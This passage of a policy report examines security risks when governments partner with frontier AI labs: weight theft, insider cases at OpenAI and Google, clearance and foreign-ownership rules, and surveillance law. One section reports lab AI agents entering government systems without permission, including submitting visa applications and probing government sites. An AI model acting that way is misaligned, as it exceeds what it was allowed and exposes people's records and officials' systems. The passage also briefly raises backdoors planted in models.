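In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One tool, released in April 2017, exploited a flaw in Windows. Within a month attackers had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Like a model's weights, the tool worked for anyone who had a copy. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tool.

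WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools in March 2017. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer with a security clearance, had taken them, and a court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for that and other crimes. The agency's own review called its everyday security "woefully lax".

These breaches show that a secure building and a vetted workforce are not enough to protect secrets, but they don't prove that agencies protect secrets worse than labs do. An agency's successes mostly stay secret, and a lab may never discover a theft or may keep quiet about it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of never become public. Agencies also face attackers who have been trying to get in for decades, while few labs had to deal with such attackers until recently.

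Government involvement may also make attackers try harder, as Hadshar and Davidson warned about a single merged project. A lab with SL4 defences would be exposed if a foreign agency made it a top priority, even if those defences were as good as before. This objection is weaker if foreign states already treat the best labs as top-priority targets, because an official connection would then add little to the threat.

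RAND also notes that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief who must work in secret. A lab is much harder to defend in a country whose own intelligence services use the state's power against organisations at home. If American officials had keys to a lab's buildings, they might protect its weights from others and still be able to take the weights themselves.

### How many people know

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose 1,000 employees know a training method, and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. If the lab limits the method to 200 employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%.

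Now suppose the government insisted on that reduction but also told 3,000 vetted officials about the method, each with a 0.01% chance of leaking it in a year, a fifth of an employee's chance. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.9995²⁰⁰ × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%.

| Who knows the method | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 employees | 39% | 92% |
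| 200 employees | 10% | 39% |
| 200 employees and 3,000 officials | 33% | 86% |
| The same people, if spies' extra efforts double every risk | 55% | 98% |

In this example, state involvement protects the secret only slightly better than the original arrangement, because telling officials cancels most of the benefit of telling fewer employees. At about 4,000 officials, the improvement disappears. The lab could get the full benefit by telling fewer employees and no officials, so the example favours state help that doesn't require sharing the secret outside the lab. Investigators can check an employee without knowing what he works on, and the NSA can attack a lab's network to find weak points without studying its training methods.

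The probabilities are invented, and the model leaves out a great deal. It treats every leak as equally harmful, although an official who knows an AI model's test scores can reveal far less than an engineer who built it. It also assumes that leaks are independent, but one stolen personnel database could expose hundreds of people at once, and a spy could recruit his friends. If each person's risk stays the same, such links lower the chance of any leak at all but raise the chance that a leak will involve many people. The model also ignores hackers who need no insider, and the chance that a lab catches a leaker before the information reaches a rival. Finally, it ignores that secrets can lose value over time. A lab that keeps a method to itself for a year may not mind much if it leaks in the fifth year.

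### The recorder at OpenAI

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint in a San Francisco criminal case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors say he hid an encrypted recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive meeting room, where he had no authority to attend meetings. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, commercial partnerships and dealings with governments. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

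*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own team of specialists in hidden surveillance devices found the device on 30 September while sweeping the room, and that the company then called the FBI. On 5 October a camera allegedly filmed Alfozan back in the room, looking behind the television. OpenAI restricted his access at some point before his arrest on 9 October, but it was also coordinating with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. His return may have been a security failure, or investigators may have wanted to see what he would do.

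In a filing of 23 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors said the engineer's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. He had allegedly sorted them by date, transcribed some with AI, and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. Prosecutors also found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting with a foreign government. OpenAI believes the device had been in place for only about two days when its team found it. If that is right, most of the recordings came from an earlier installation or another device that the company had missed.

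The prosecutors' claims about Saudi Arabia rest mainly on the OpenAI employee's contacts and travel plans. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, the day his parental leave was to start. Antena 3 adds that he was allegedly in touch with the Saudi communications minister and had asked OpenAI's AI tool about the company's meetings with Saudi officials and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

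None of this proves that he worked for a government. Engineers often talk to possible employers, and his lawyer says he has no covert ties to the Saudi state. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that he had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November, which fits poorly with a plan to leave for good. Prosecutors, however, cited a former Twitter employee who was accused of helping Saudi officials and left the country before he could be charged.

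As of late November he faced one count of intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors said that month that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent, although one told the court that his computer held trade-secret material. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

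Jay Clayton had said much earlier, in the Justice Department's announcement of the arrest, that the case showed why Trump's creation of the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton chairs, was so important. After the force's first meeting, he cited the case again as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. Clayton may be too quick to see such threats because they make his task force more important.

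### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding is further along. Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which got round Google's monitoring. Over about a year he took more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of the chips into one supercomputer.

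Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China, still without telling Google. While he was away, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building to make it look as if he was working in the United States.

Google did not notice until December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google soon learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and checked his earlier uploads. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

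The engineer's conviction for economic espionage required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state, but not that Chinese intelligence had sent him. The evidence included his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure as good as the world's best. Intelligence agencies that watch for foreign spies might have missed an ambitious engineer who started on his own.

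### Would clearance rules have stopped them?

An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, so a strict clearance rule would probably have kept both men away from the most sensitive work. But it would exclude thousands of honest people along with one thief. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees may since have become citizens, but a lab that hired only people with clearances would still lose much of its staff to competitors.

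Citizenship is also a poor guide to intentions. Schulte was an American, and Alfozan was close to becoming one. Once he was a citizen, only the background investigation could have kept him from getting a clearance. An investigator might have asked about his Saudi contacts, and the clearance rules would have required Ding to report his foreign business. But applicants can lie, and Ding was already deceiving his employer.

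More ordinary precautions would have dealt with the conduct itself. Rooms built for classified discussions bar unapproved devices and staff without permission. OpenAI could have locked its meeting room, disabled the television's USB ports and stopped its internal AI tool from showing an engineer where executives meet. Google could have blocked uploads to personal accounts or treated a long series of them as suspicious, even when each file looked harmless. RAND puts such controls at SL3, which doesn't depend on government help.

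The state was most useful after the companies had found something suspicious. FBI agents searched Alfozan's devices and prosecutors brought Ding to trial, but the government didn't need a stake in either company, and officials didn't need to learn how the companies train their models. Closer involvement might help more against a professional spy who makes fewer mistakes, but these two cases involved amateurs and provide little evidence of how a professional would work.

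### Could better security speed up a race?

Some people doubt that better security is desirable. *Hot Take*, a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as it was trained, nobody could profit from training one, so companies would have little reason to invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so all of them would race to build it first. Each improvement in security might therefore encourage more investment and a faster race.

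As the author notes, leading governments can probably already steal from the labs, yet OpenAI was raising $40 billion when the essay appeared. One explanation is that a foreign government that steals a model can't easily sell it to American banks and may not have the chips to serve many customers. The lab therefore keeps most of its revenue for the months until the model is out of date. If so, investors have little to fear from spies, and better security would not speed up their spending much. The argument that theft discourages investment applies better to states than to companies, because a military lead disappears as soon as the rival has the same model.

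The essay also sets aside the danger that thieves will misuse what they steal, which Ladish considers decisive. He thinks a government or group that steals a powerful model from a careful lab is likely to be under pressure to catch up, and so is unlikely to adopt that lab's precautions.

Theft can also speed up a race by erasing the lead that would let a lab slow down. A lab that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety tests and still release its model first. If a rival has a copy of the weights from the first day, every week of testing puts the lab behind. Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security at the labs largely for this reason. His argument assumes that the leader would use the time for safety, which investors or generals might not allow.

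## Whether government secrets are safe inside AI labs

A government that works closely with a lab puts its own secrets at risk, because some of them will pass through the lab's software or become known to its employees. Companies have handled American secrets for decades under detailed rules. But those rules best fit firms such as Lockheed Martin, whose staff and owners are mostly American and whose secret products go to one main customer. A frontier lab hires and raises money around the world, and it sells the public nearly the same model that the government uses.

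### How classified material reaches a lab

In the simplest arrangement, hardly any secret government material reaches the AI lab. The lab installs a copy of its model on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. An analyst's questions and the model's answers stay on computers that the agency or an approved cloud company controls. The Cairo Review notes that Anthropic had put Claude into classified environments before its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories.

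Information starts to flow back to the lab when the model makes mistakes. Suppose it keeps misreading a certain kind of intercepted message. An engineer with a clearance can examine the error at the agency, but most of the people who will train the next model have no clearance. He might invent a message that causes the same error and take that back to them. If he does it badly, the invented message will resemble the real one too closely.

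An agency may also want to train the model further on its own files, but models can memorise what they are trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. An agency would therefore have to treat weights trained on secret files as secret, and the lab could not reuse them for other customers.

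The June 2026 order provides for classified testing before release, which creates a similar problem. A lab can fix a dangerous ability only if officials describe what they found, but a detailed description reveals which attacks worry the government and how well it can measure them.

Labs also hire people who already know state secrets. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA. All three have a lifelong duty to keep what they learned secret, and there is no public sign that any of them has broken it. But when a company asks a former official which products an agency might want, he can hardly forget what he knows the agency can do.

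### What leaks without a document

The NSA's reported use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks shows how much a lab could learn without receiving any secret files. The Cairo Review presumes the purpose was to prepare future attacks, though the NSA also defends American networks.

If the reports are right, an Anthropic engineer who helped the NSA with this work might notice that it kept asking about one make of router, and conclude that the agency expected to find it in the networks it was targeting. If the questions suddenly stopped, she could infer that the agency had probably either got in or given up. She could also learn from a request for help what the NSA could not do by itself, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know.

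The software flaws that a model finds are a different kind of secret, because other people can discover them independently. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 undisclosed flaws by Ablon and Bogart, estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year. At that rate, an agency that starts with 100 flaws still has about 84 after three years. If models like Mythos raised the rate to 30%, a figure invented here for illustration, the agency would have about 34.

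Anthropic may be raising that rate itself. Its Project Glasswing partners use Mythos to find and fix flaws, so they may fix one that the NSA found with the same model. A US government committee weighs whether to keep a newly found flaw secret or tell the software's maker. An engineer who learned that the committee had decided to keep a flaw secret would have to stay silent, even if the maker were a Glasswing partner.

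Chinese officials who read the press reports also learned which tool to worry about, and could search their own networks with the best model available to them. They didn't need to break into Anthropic to learn this, and the information could have come from an official who talked to reporters as easily as from the company.

| Arrangement | What could reach the lab | What the agency loses by preventing it |
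|---|---|---|
| Agency staff run the model on an isolated network | Little more than which model the agency bought | Quick repairs |
| Lab engineers work inside the agency | Its tasks, targets and weak points | Expert help |
| Officials test a model before release | What they fear and how well they can measure it | A lab that can fix the faults they find |
| The agency trains the model on its own files | The contents of those files, if the weights leave the building | The lab's help in improving the model |

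### Which companies and managers need clearance

*A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (2026), by The Steady State and former CIA lawyer Steven Cash, explains the American rules for contractors. The government decides separately whether a company may do classified work, whether a person may see classified information, and whether that person needs a particular secret for their job.

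The company's permission is called a facility clearance, though it covers the business rather than a building. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company by showing that it needs access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then handles most cases. The agency can clear a company without letting the company keep secret material on its own premises, in which case employees do the work at government sites. This would suit a lab that wants to keep its main offices open to foreign researchers.

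At least three officials in the company need personal clearances: the senior manager accountable for security, the officer who runs the security programme day to day, and the person in charge of detecting insider threats. A chief executive who holds the first of these roles would ordinarily need one. The company may formally exclude other executives and directors from classified information and from authority over it, if the government agrees.

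Excluding its chief executive from classified information may be convenient for a lab if he is too busy for a background investigation or unlikely to pass one. But his subordinates then could not tell him about the company's classified work. If Anthropic's leaders wanted to know whether an agency was respecting the company's limits on surveillance, they might need clearances to see the evidence.

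These rules also protect only the information that the government gives a contractor. They do not require clearances for everyone who helped build a commercial product that the government buys, so engineers without clearances can train a model that is later given access to the country's most secret files. If one of those engineers had hidden a harmful behaviour in the model, requiring clearances for the staff who installed it would not protect the government.

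### Foreign investors and foreign staff

The Pentagon agency also examines what it calls foreign ownership, control or influence. The Steady State and Cash describe the test as whether a foreign interest could sway the company's decisions in a way that endangers secrets or harms classified work. On a standard form, the company reports foreign holdings of 5% or more in any class of shares, foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign revenues. The government can then impose conditions. The strictest common kind is a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with clearances exercise a foreign owner's voting rights.

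Several governments have invested in the labs through state funds. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Such a fund could own tens of billions of dollars in shares and still be under the 5% threshold, since 5% of Anthropic was worth about $63.5 billion at the closing price on its first day of trading.

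A small shareholder's votes give it little power over a company. A foreign state could have more influence if it supplied electricity and land for a data centre, lent money, or bought AI services for its whole population. The form covers debts and revenue as well as shares, so it can reveal some of this influence. But the answers describe the company on the day it fills in the form, and a lab that raises tens of billions of dollars in a year may have different backers a few months later.

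Foreign staff pose a harder problem, since clearances normally go only to citizens. A lab can form a separate team of cleared Americans, as big technology companies have done for years. But the team would still depend on colleagues without clearances to explain and repair the model. The export ban on Fable 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which gave an idea of how hard it is to separate the two groups.

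### What Snowden's clearance did not prevent

Edward Snowden is the best-known example of a contractor's employee who gave away secrets. In 2013 he worked at an NSA site in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company. He had a top secret clearance and had previously worked for the CIA and for another contractor, Dell. That June, newspapers began publishing documents he had taken, which revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A congressional committee later said he took 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes.

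A background investigation cannot reliably predict whether someone will come to believe his employer is doing wrong. Snowden already had a clearance when he took the job at Booz Allen, and he told the *South China Morning Post* that he took it to gather evidence. The Justice Department later accused the private company that had reviewed his background in 2011 of skipping steps in hundreds of thousands of investigations. But even a thorough investigation that year might have found nothing wrong with him.

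The clearance system gave the government a clear legal case against Snowden. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act within weeks, but he had already left the country, and he has lived in Russia ever since. He was able to do the damage because he maintained computer systems and could reach far more files than he needed. The NSA responded by requiring two people for sensitive tasks and planning to cut the number of its system administrators by about 90%.

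An engineer who maintains an AI model for an agency could have more revealing access than Snowden did. If he could read everyone's questions, he would see what the whole agency was working on, and he might object to some of it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and some of its engineers presumably joined because they care about such limits. A clearance would not change their minds, but a rule that no engineer can read the questions alone would make it harder for one of them to act on his objections.

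### The vetting of Nvidia's chief executive

The troubles of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, show how the US government vets an executive it considers indispensable. Nvidia makes chips, but the same questions could one day arise about the chief executives of AI labs.

The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US officials knew of Nvidia's Jensen Huang's connection to Alice Huang (no relation) and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. China denies the allegation. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded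 whether she was a spy. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* says no public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation or that Nvidia's secrets were compromised.

Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed for his return. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that officials assured board members by telephone that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not regard his return as a problem. The assurances did not cover Alice Huang. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had reviewed what the agencies knew about the pair. But the CIA director and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser,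 took no part in the effort to bring Huang back. Earlier in the year, Rubio had warned in a classified memorandum that Huang was close to a woman known to be in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer.

Trump then said publicly that the government had "no reason to believe" that Huang's return posed a national security risk, and that it had no evidence of unlawful conduct (Associated Press, in Huamani's *Nvidia Board Unanimously Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026)). These are different standards, because an executive who has broken no law may still be open to blackmail or flattery. Officials who decide on clearances are supposed to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, whereas a prosecutor who has doubts doesn't bring charges. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked which officials had advised the board and on what basis it had concluded there was no risk.

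The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over Nvidia's board. A Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened", according to Cook's *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (2026). The act lets the government put its orders first, but not choose a company's chief executive. However, one unnamed official told the Post that the government could use the act to force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. If the report is true, officials considered using a law meant to secure supplies to reinstate a chief executive whom some of their colleagues distrusted.

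Reports conflict on what happened to Huang's own security clearance. According to CNN, cited in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s security clearance that helped him access US’s nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026), the Energy Department gave him a clearance for nuclear secrets in 2019 because Nvidia works with Los Alamos on supercomputers. Officials reportedly reassessed it in March 2026, when he joined the president's science council, and have since revoked it. In late November, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) reported that sources said he still had one. On 4 December, CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reported that it had ended when he resigned and that nobody had restored it. The difference matters because a revocation, unlike a lapse on leaving a job, suggests that somebody judged him a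 risk.

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said the affair had lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, and that he had not volunteered it to Nvidia's board (The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026)). He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information or believing she was a Chinese intelligence asset. He also said his lawyers had advised him that he did not have to disclose her on his clearance form. Whether they were right depends on facts that are not public, including when he filled in the form and what he told the lawyers. Representative Brian Mast, who had questioned him in private two days earlier, said Huang knew essentially nothing about his clearance or his duty to report relationships with foreigners.

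The clearance system relies heavily on such reports, and Huang's case shows a weakness in excluding a chief executive from classified work. An excluded executive sees no secret files, but he also has no clearance that obliges him to report a foreign lover to the government. He still decides what his company sells to the government and its rivals.

Huang also said that he "never received a defensive intelligence briefing", or government warning, about Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Officials may have stayed silent to protect their surveillance. CBS News says that Rubio's memorandum drew on intercepts of her conversations, and a warning to him could have revealed to her that the Americans were listening. The intercepts have since become public. DiMolfetta's *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses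 against tech espionage* (2026) reports that some company executives complain that government help against foreign spies is often one-sided. An agency that wants to protect its sources will sometimes leave a company unprotected, and closer ties with a lab would not remove that conflict.

Senators of both parties now want tighter control. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether supposedly American companies could hold the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)). Huang told the same hearing that Nvidia had already set up a board committee on national security and export controls. After questioning Nvidia's general counsel, Mast said that the company's controls had probably been those of a video game chip maker (KIOS's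 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). The AI labs have grown even faster than Nvidia did, so their controls may also have failed to keep up.

### When a lab's agents enter government systems

A newer risk is that a lab's software may enter a government system without permission, which vetting people does not prevent. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as finding a website and filling in its forms. Anthropic's agents, for example, sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. An OpenAI agent also reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

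Public websites like these should not hold classified information. The visa applications were mainly a nuisance, since somebody had to find and trace them. But the systems behind such sites store passport details and medical claims, which could be useful to a foreign intelligence service in much the same way as the personnel files stolen in 2015. Officials who notice an unexplained visitor can't tell at first whether it is a lab's experiment or a foreign attack, and they may accuse the wrong country.

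How soon a lab tells the government therefore matters a good deal. MeriTalk quotes Clayton as saying that the government "immediately" told Anthropic to help repair the damage, but this does not show how long the visa applications, sent between May and August, had gone unnoticed. A foreign government has less power than Washington to insist on prompt reports. An American reporting rule would help Australia only if it covered foreign systems and somebody passed the reports on.

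Agencies may install AI agents on isolated networks, which agents on the public internet can't reach. An agent working for an analyst might be able to open every file she can, and it could read thousands in the time she takes to read one. It might also combine them into a summary that is more secret than any of the files, because under American rules a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something new. An agency can reduce this risk by giving each agent access only to the files its task requires, a precaution the NSA failed to take with Snowden.

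### Would the government be safer without the labs?

The best reply to these worries is that the government's own systems are often less secure. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten critical systems that were between 8 and 51 years old and found that several had known security weaknesses. Models like Mythos can find flaws that years of testing have missed. An agency that refuses such help keeps its secrets from the lab but may leave them open to a foreign hacker with a similar model.

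Employees may also get around a ban. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had uploaded sensitive but unclassified contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. He had special permission, but most staff in his department had to use approved tools, including a government chatbot that kept their questions inside federal networks. If officials find such tools much worse than commercial ones, more of them will ask for exceptions or ignore the rules. A frontier model on the agency's own network would remove much of the reason to do either.

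This reply is persuasive for finding and repairing flaws in ordinary government systems, because an attacker could discover most of what the lab learns. It is weaker for intelligence operations, where one careless engineer could reveal a target that the agency had spent years trying to reach. For these operations, the government can buy the model and keep the lab's staff out of them. It could also download an open-weight model without telling anyone, though many of the best are Chinese.

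Either choice requires experts who can install, test and repair a model without help from the company that made it. The Straits Times reports that AI companies mostly offer between $200,000 and $500,000 for counter-intelligence jobs, well above public-sector pay. Agencies that already struggle to keep their security specialists would also have to compete with the labs for AI engineers.

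## Whether customers, rivals and foreign governments could trust a state-linked lab

A partnership between a lab and the government also affects outsiders who never agreed to it. A law firm may have put its clients' contracts into the lab's chatbot. A competing lab may have shown its next model to the officials who manage the government's shares. A foreign ministry may run its services on a model that the US government can switch off. US officials can already do much of what these outsiders fear while the labs are privately owned, so the question is how much a state link would add to the risk.

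### Subpoenas and warrants

American investigators need stronger legal grounds to obtain more revealing data. OpenAI (2025) requires at least a subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge, before it hands over a user's name or payment details. It releases the text of a conversation only with a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. It may disclose data without a subpoena or warrant in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It tells users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional.

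Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the law also requires a warrant for conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects the contents of electronic communications, and courts have long treated search engine queries as contents. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have served warrants on both OpenAI and xAI. But xAI's own policy is looser, because it mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants without saying that conversations require a warrant.

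Governments are asking OpenAI for data far more often than they used to.

| Period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold between its report for late 2024 and the latest figures in *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests, which covered 84 accounts. Anthropic reported no requests at all in the first half of that year and two requests for content in the second half, and it complied with both. Anthropic asks agencies to go directly to the customer where possible, which gives a business the chance to respond through its own lawyers.

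These numbers are tiny for companies with so many users, but one warrant can cover many people. An agent in Maine obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account that had entered a known prompt. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one such account could probably list everyone who had typed the same thing. Google faced similar warrants for every phone near a given place at a given time. They grew to more than a quarter of all its US warrants, until it changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. A lab would find it harder to make such a change, because customers like a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations.

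### Section 702 and the PRISM disclosures

Companies are allowed to report intelligence demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for the whole of 2024. Because both ranges start at zero, a customer can't tell whether either company received any.

The most important intelligence power has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains how it works. Officials write procedures for choosing targets and handling their messages, which a secret court approves for up to a year. The government can then order companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without court approval for each person. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap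 plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. Messages that Americans send to those people end up in the same database.

The targets need not have done anything wrong. A foreign trade official who drafts his negotiating position with an American chatbot could be a target if the lab counts as a communications provider. It probably does, because the definition includes companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. Congress widened the definition in 2024. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, says it did so because the secret court had ruled that the government could not compel a cloud data centre to help. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the law now reaches a "dizzying range" of companies. The government might therefore serve its order for an AI customer's data on the owner of the computers instead of the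 lab.

The public learned about this kind of collection in June 2013, when Snowden leaked slides about a programme called PRISM. The slides listed nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide referred to collection directly from the companies' servers, which the companies denied. A federal oversight board later explained that the government sent a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over that account's messages. Yahoo had challenged such orders in secret, under threat of a fine of $250,000 a day, and lost.

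That October, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were also tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, apparently without either company's knowledge. A lab could therefore truthfully tell customers that it discloses only what the law requires, without knowing that the government had secretly collected more of their data.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Existing orders remain valid until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). If a company refuses to comply, the government can ask the secret court to compel it, and the court typically has up to 30 days to rule (Defense One, 2026). Yahoo tried to refuse during a similar lapse in 2008, but the court decided that the old order still bound it, according to the Brennan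 Center. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a renewal in case companies began to refuse.

Congress seems likely to renew Section 702 in some form, since the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). The main dispute is over whether agents should need a warrant to search the database for Americans. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many foreign businesses would be safer under that rule, though the NSA could still intercept their traffic outside the United States.

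### What a government stake would add for customers

None of these powers depends on owning shares, and owning shares would not let the government read customers' files. But a director it appointed might learn that a European aircraft maker had tripled its use of the lab's model and was negotiating a discount. The aircraft maker's competitors would like to know that, and the aircraft maker would never find out that an official had seen it.

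Informal requests worry privacy lawyers more. The Stored Communications Act bars companies that serve the public from volunteering their customers' conversations to the government, except in emergencies and a few other cases. But from late 2001, AT&T and other telephone companies helped the NSA collect communications without court orders. Customers sued after the press exposed the programme, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity in the same law that created Section 702. The government owned none of these companies. Another telephone company, Qwest, refused to help. Its former chief executive later claimed that it lost government contracts as a result, but he never proved it.

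A small stake would probably make such requests only slightly harder to refuse, since labs already depend on the government for chips, permits and export licences. Control would make a bigger difference. Customers currently rely on the lab to examine each demand and fight unlawful ones, and managers chosen by the government would be less inclined to take the government to court.

If a court treated the lab as part of the government, however, the Fourth Amendment would restrict the lab's searches of its customers' data, just as the First Amendment bound Amtrak. Customers would therefore be most exposed if officials ran the lab in practice but courts still regarded it as private. Fannie Mae has been in roughly that position since 2008.

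### Legal protection for a rival's secrets

A lab that lets officials test an unreleased model gives them information that competitors would want, such as the model's abilities, faults and release date. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. According to govinfo's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, the ban also covers private-sector employees on certain official assignments to an agency, which might include an AI engineer on loan. An engineer working there as an ordinary contractor may not be covered, though his contract will usually bind him to secrecy.

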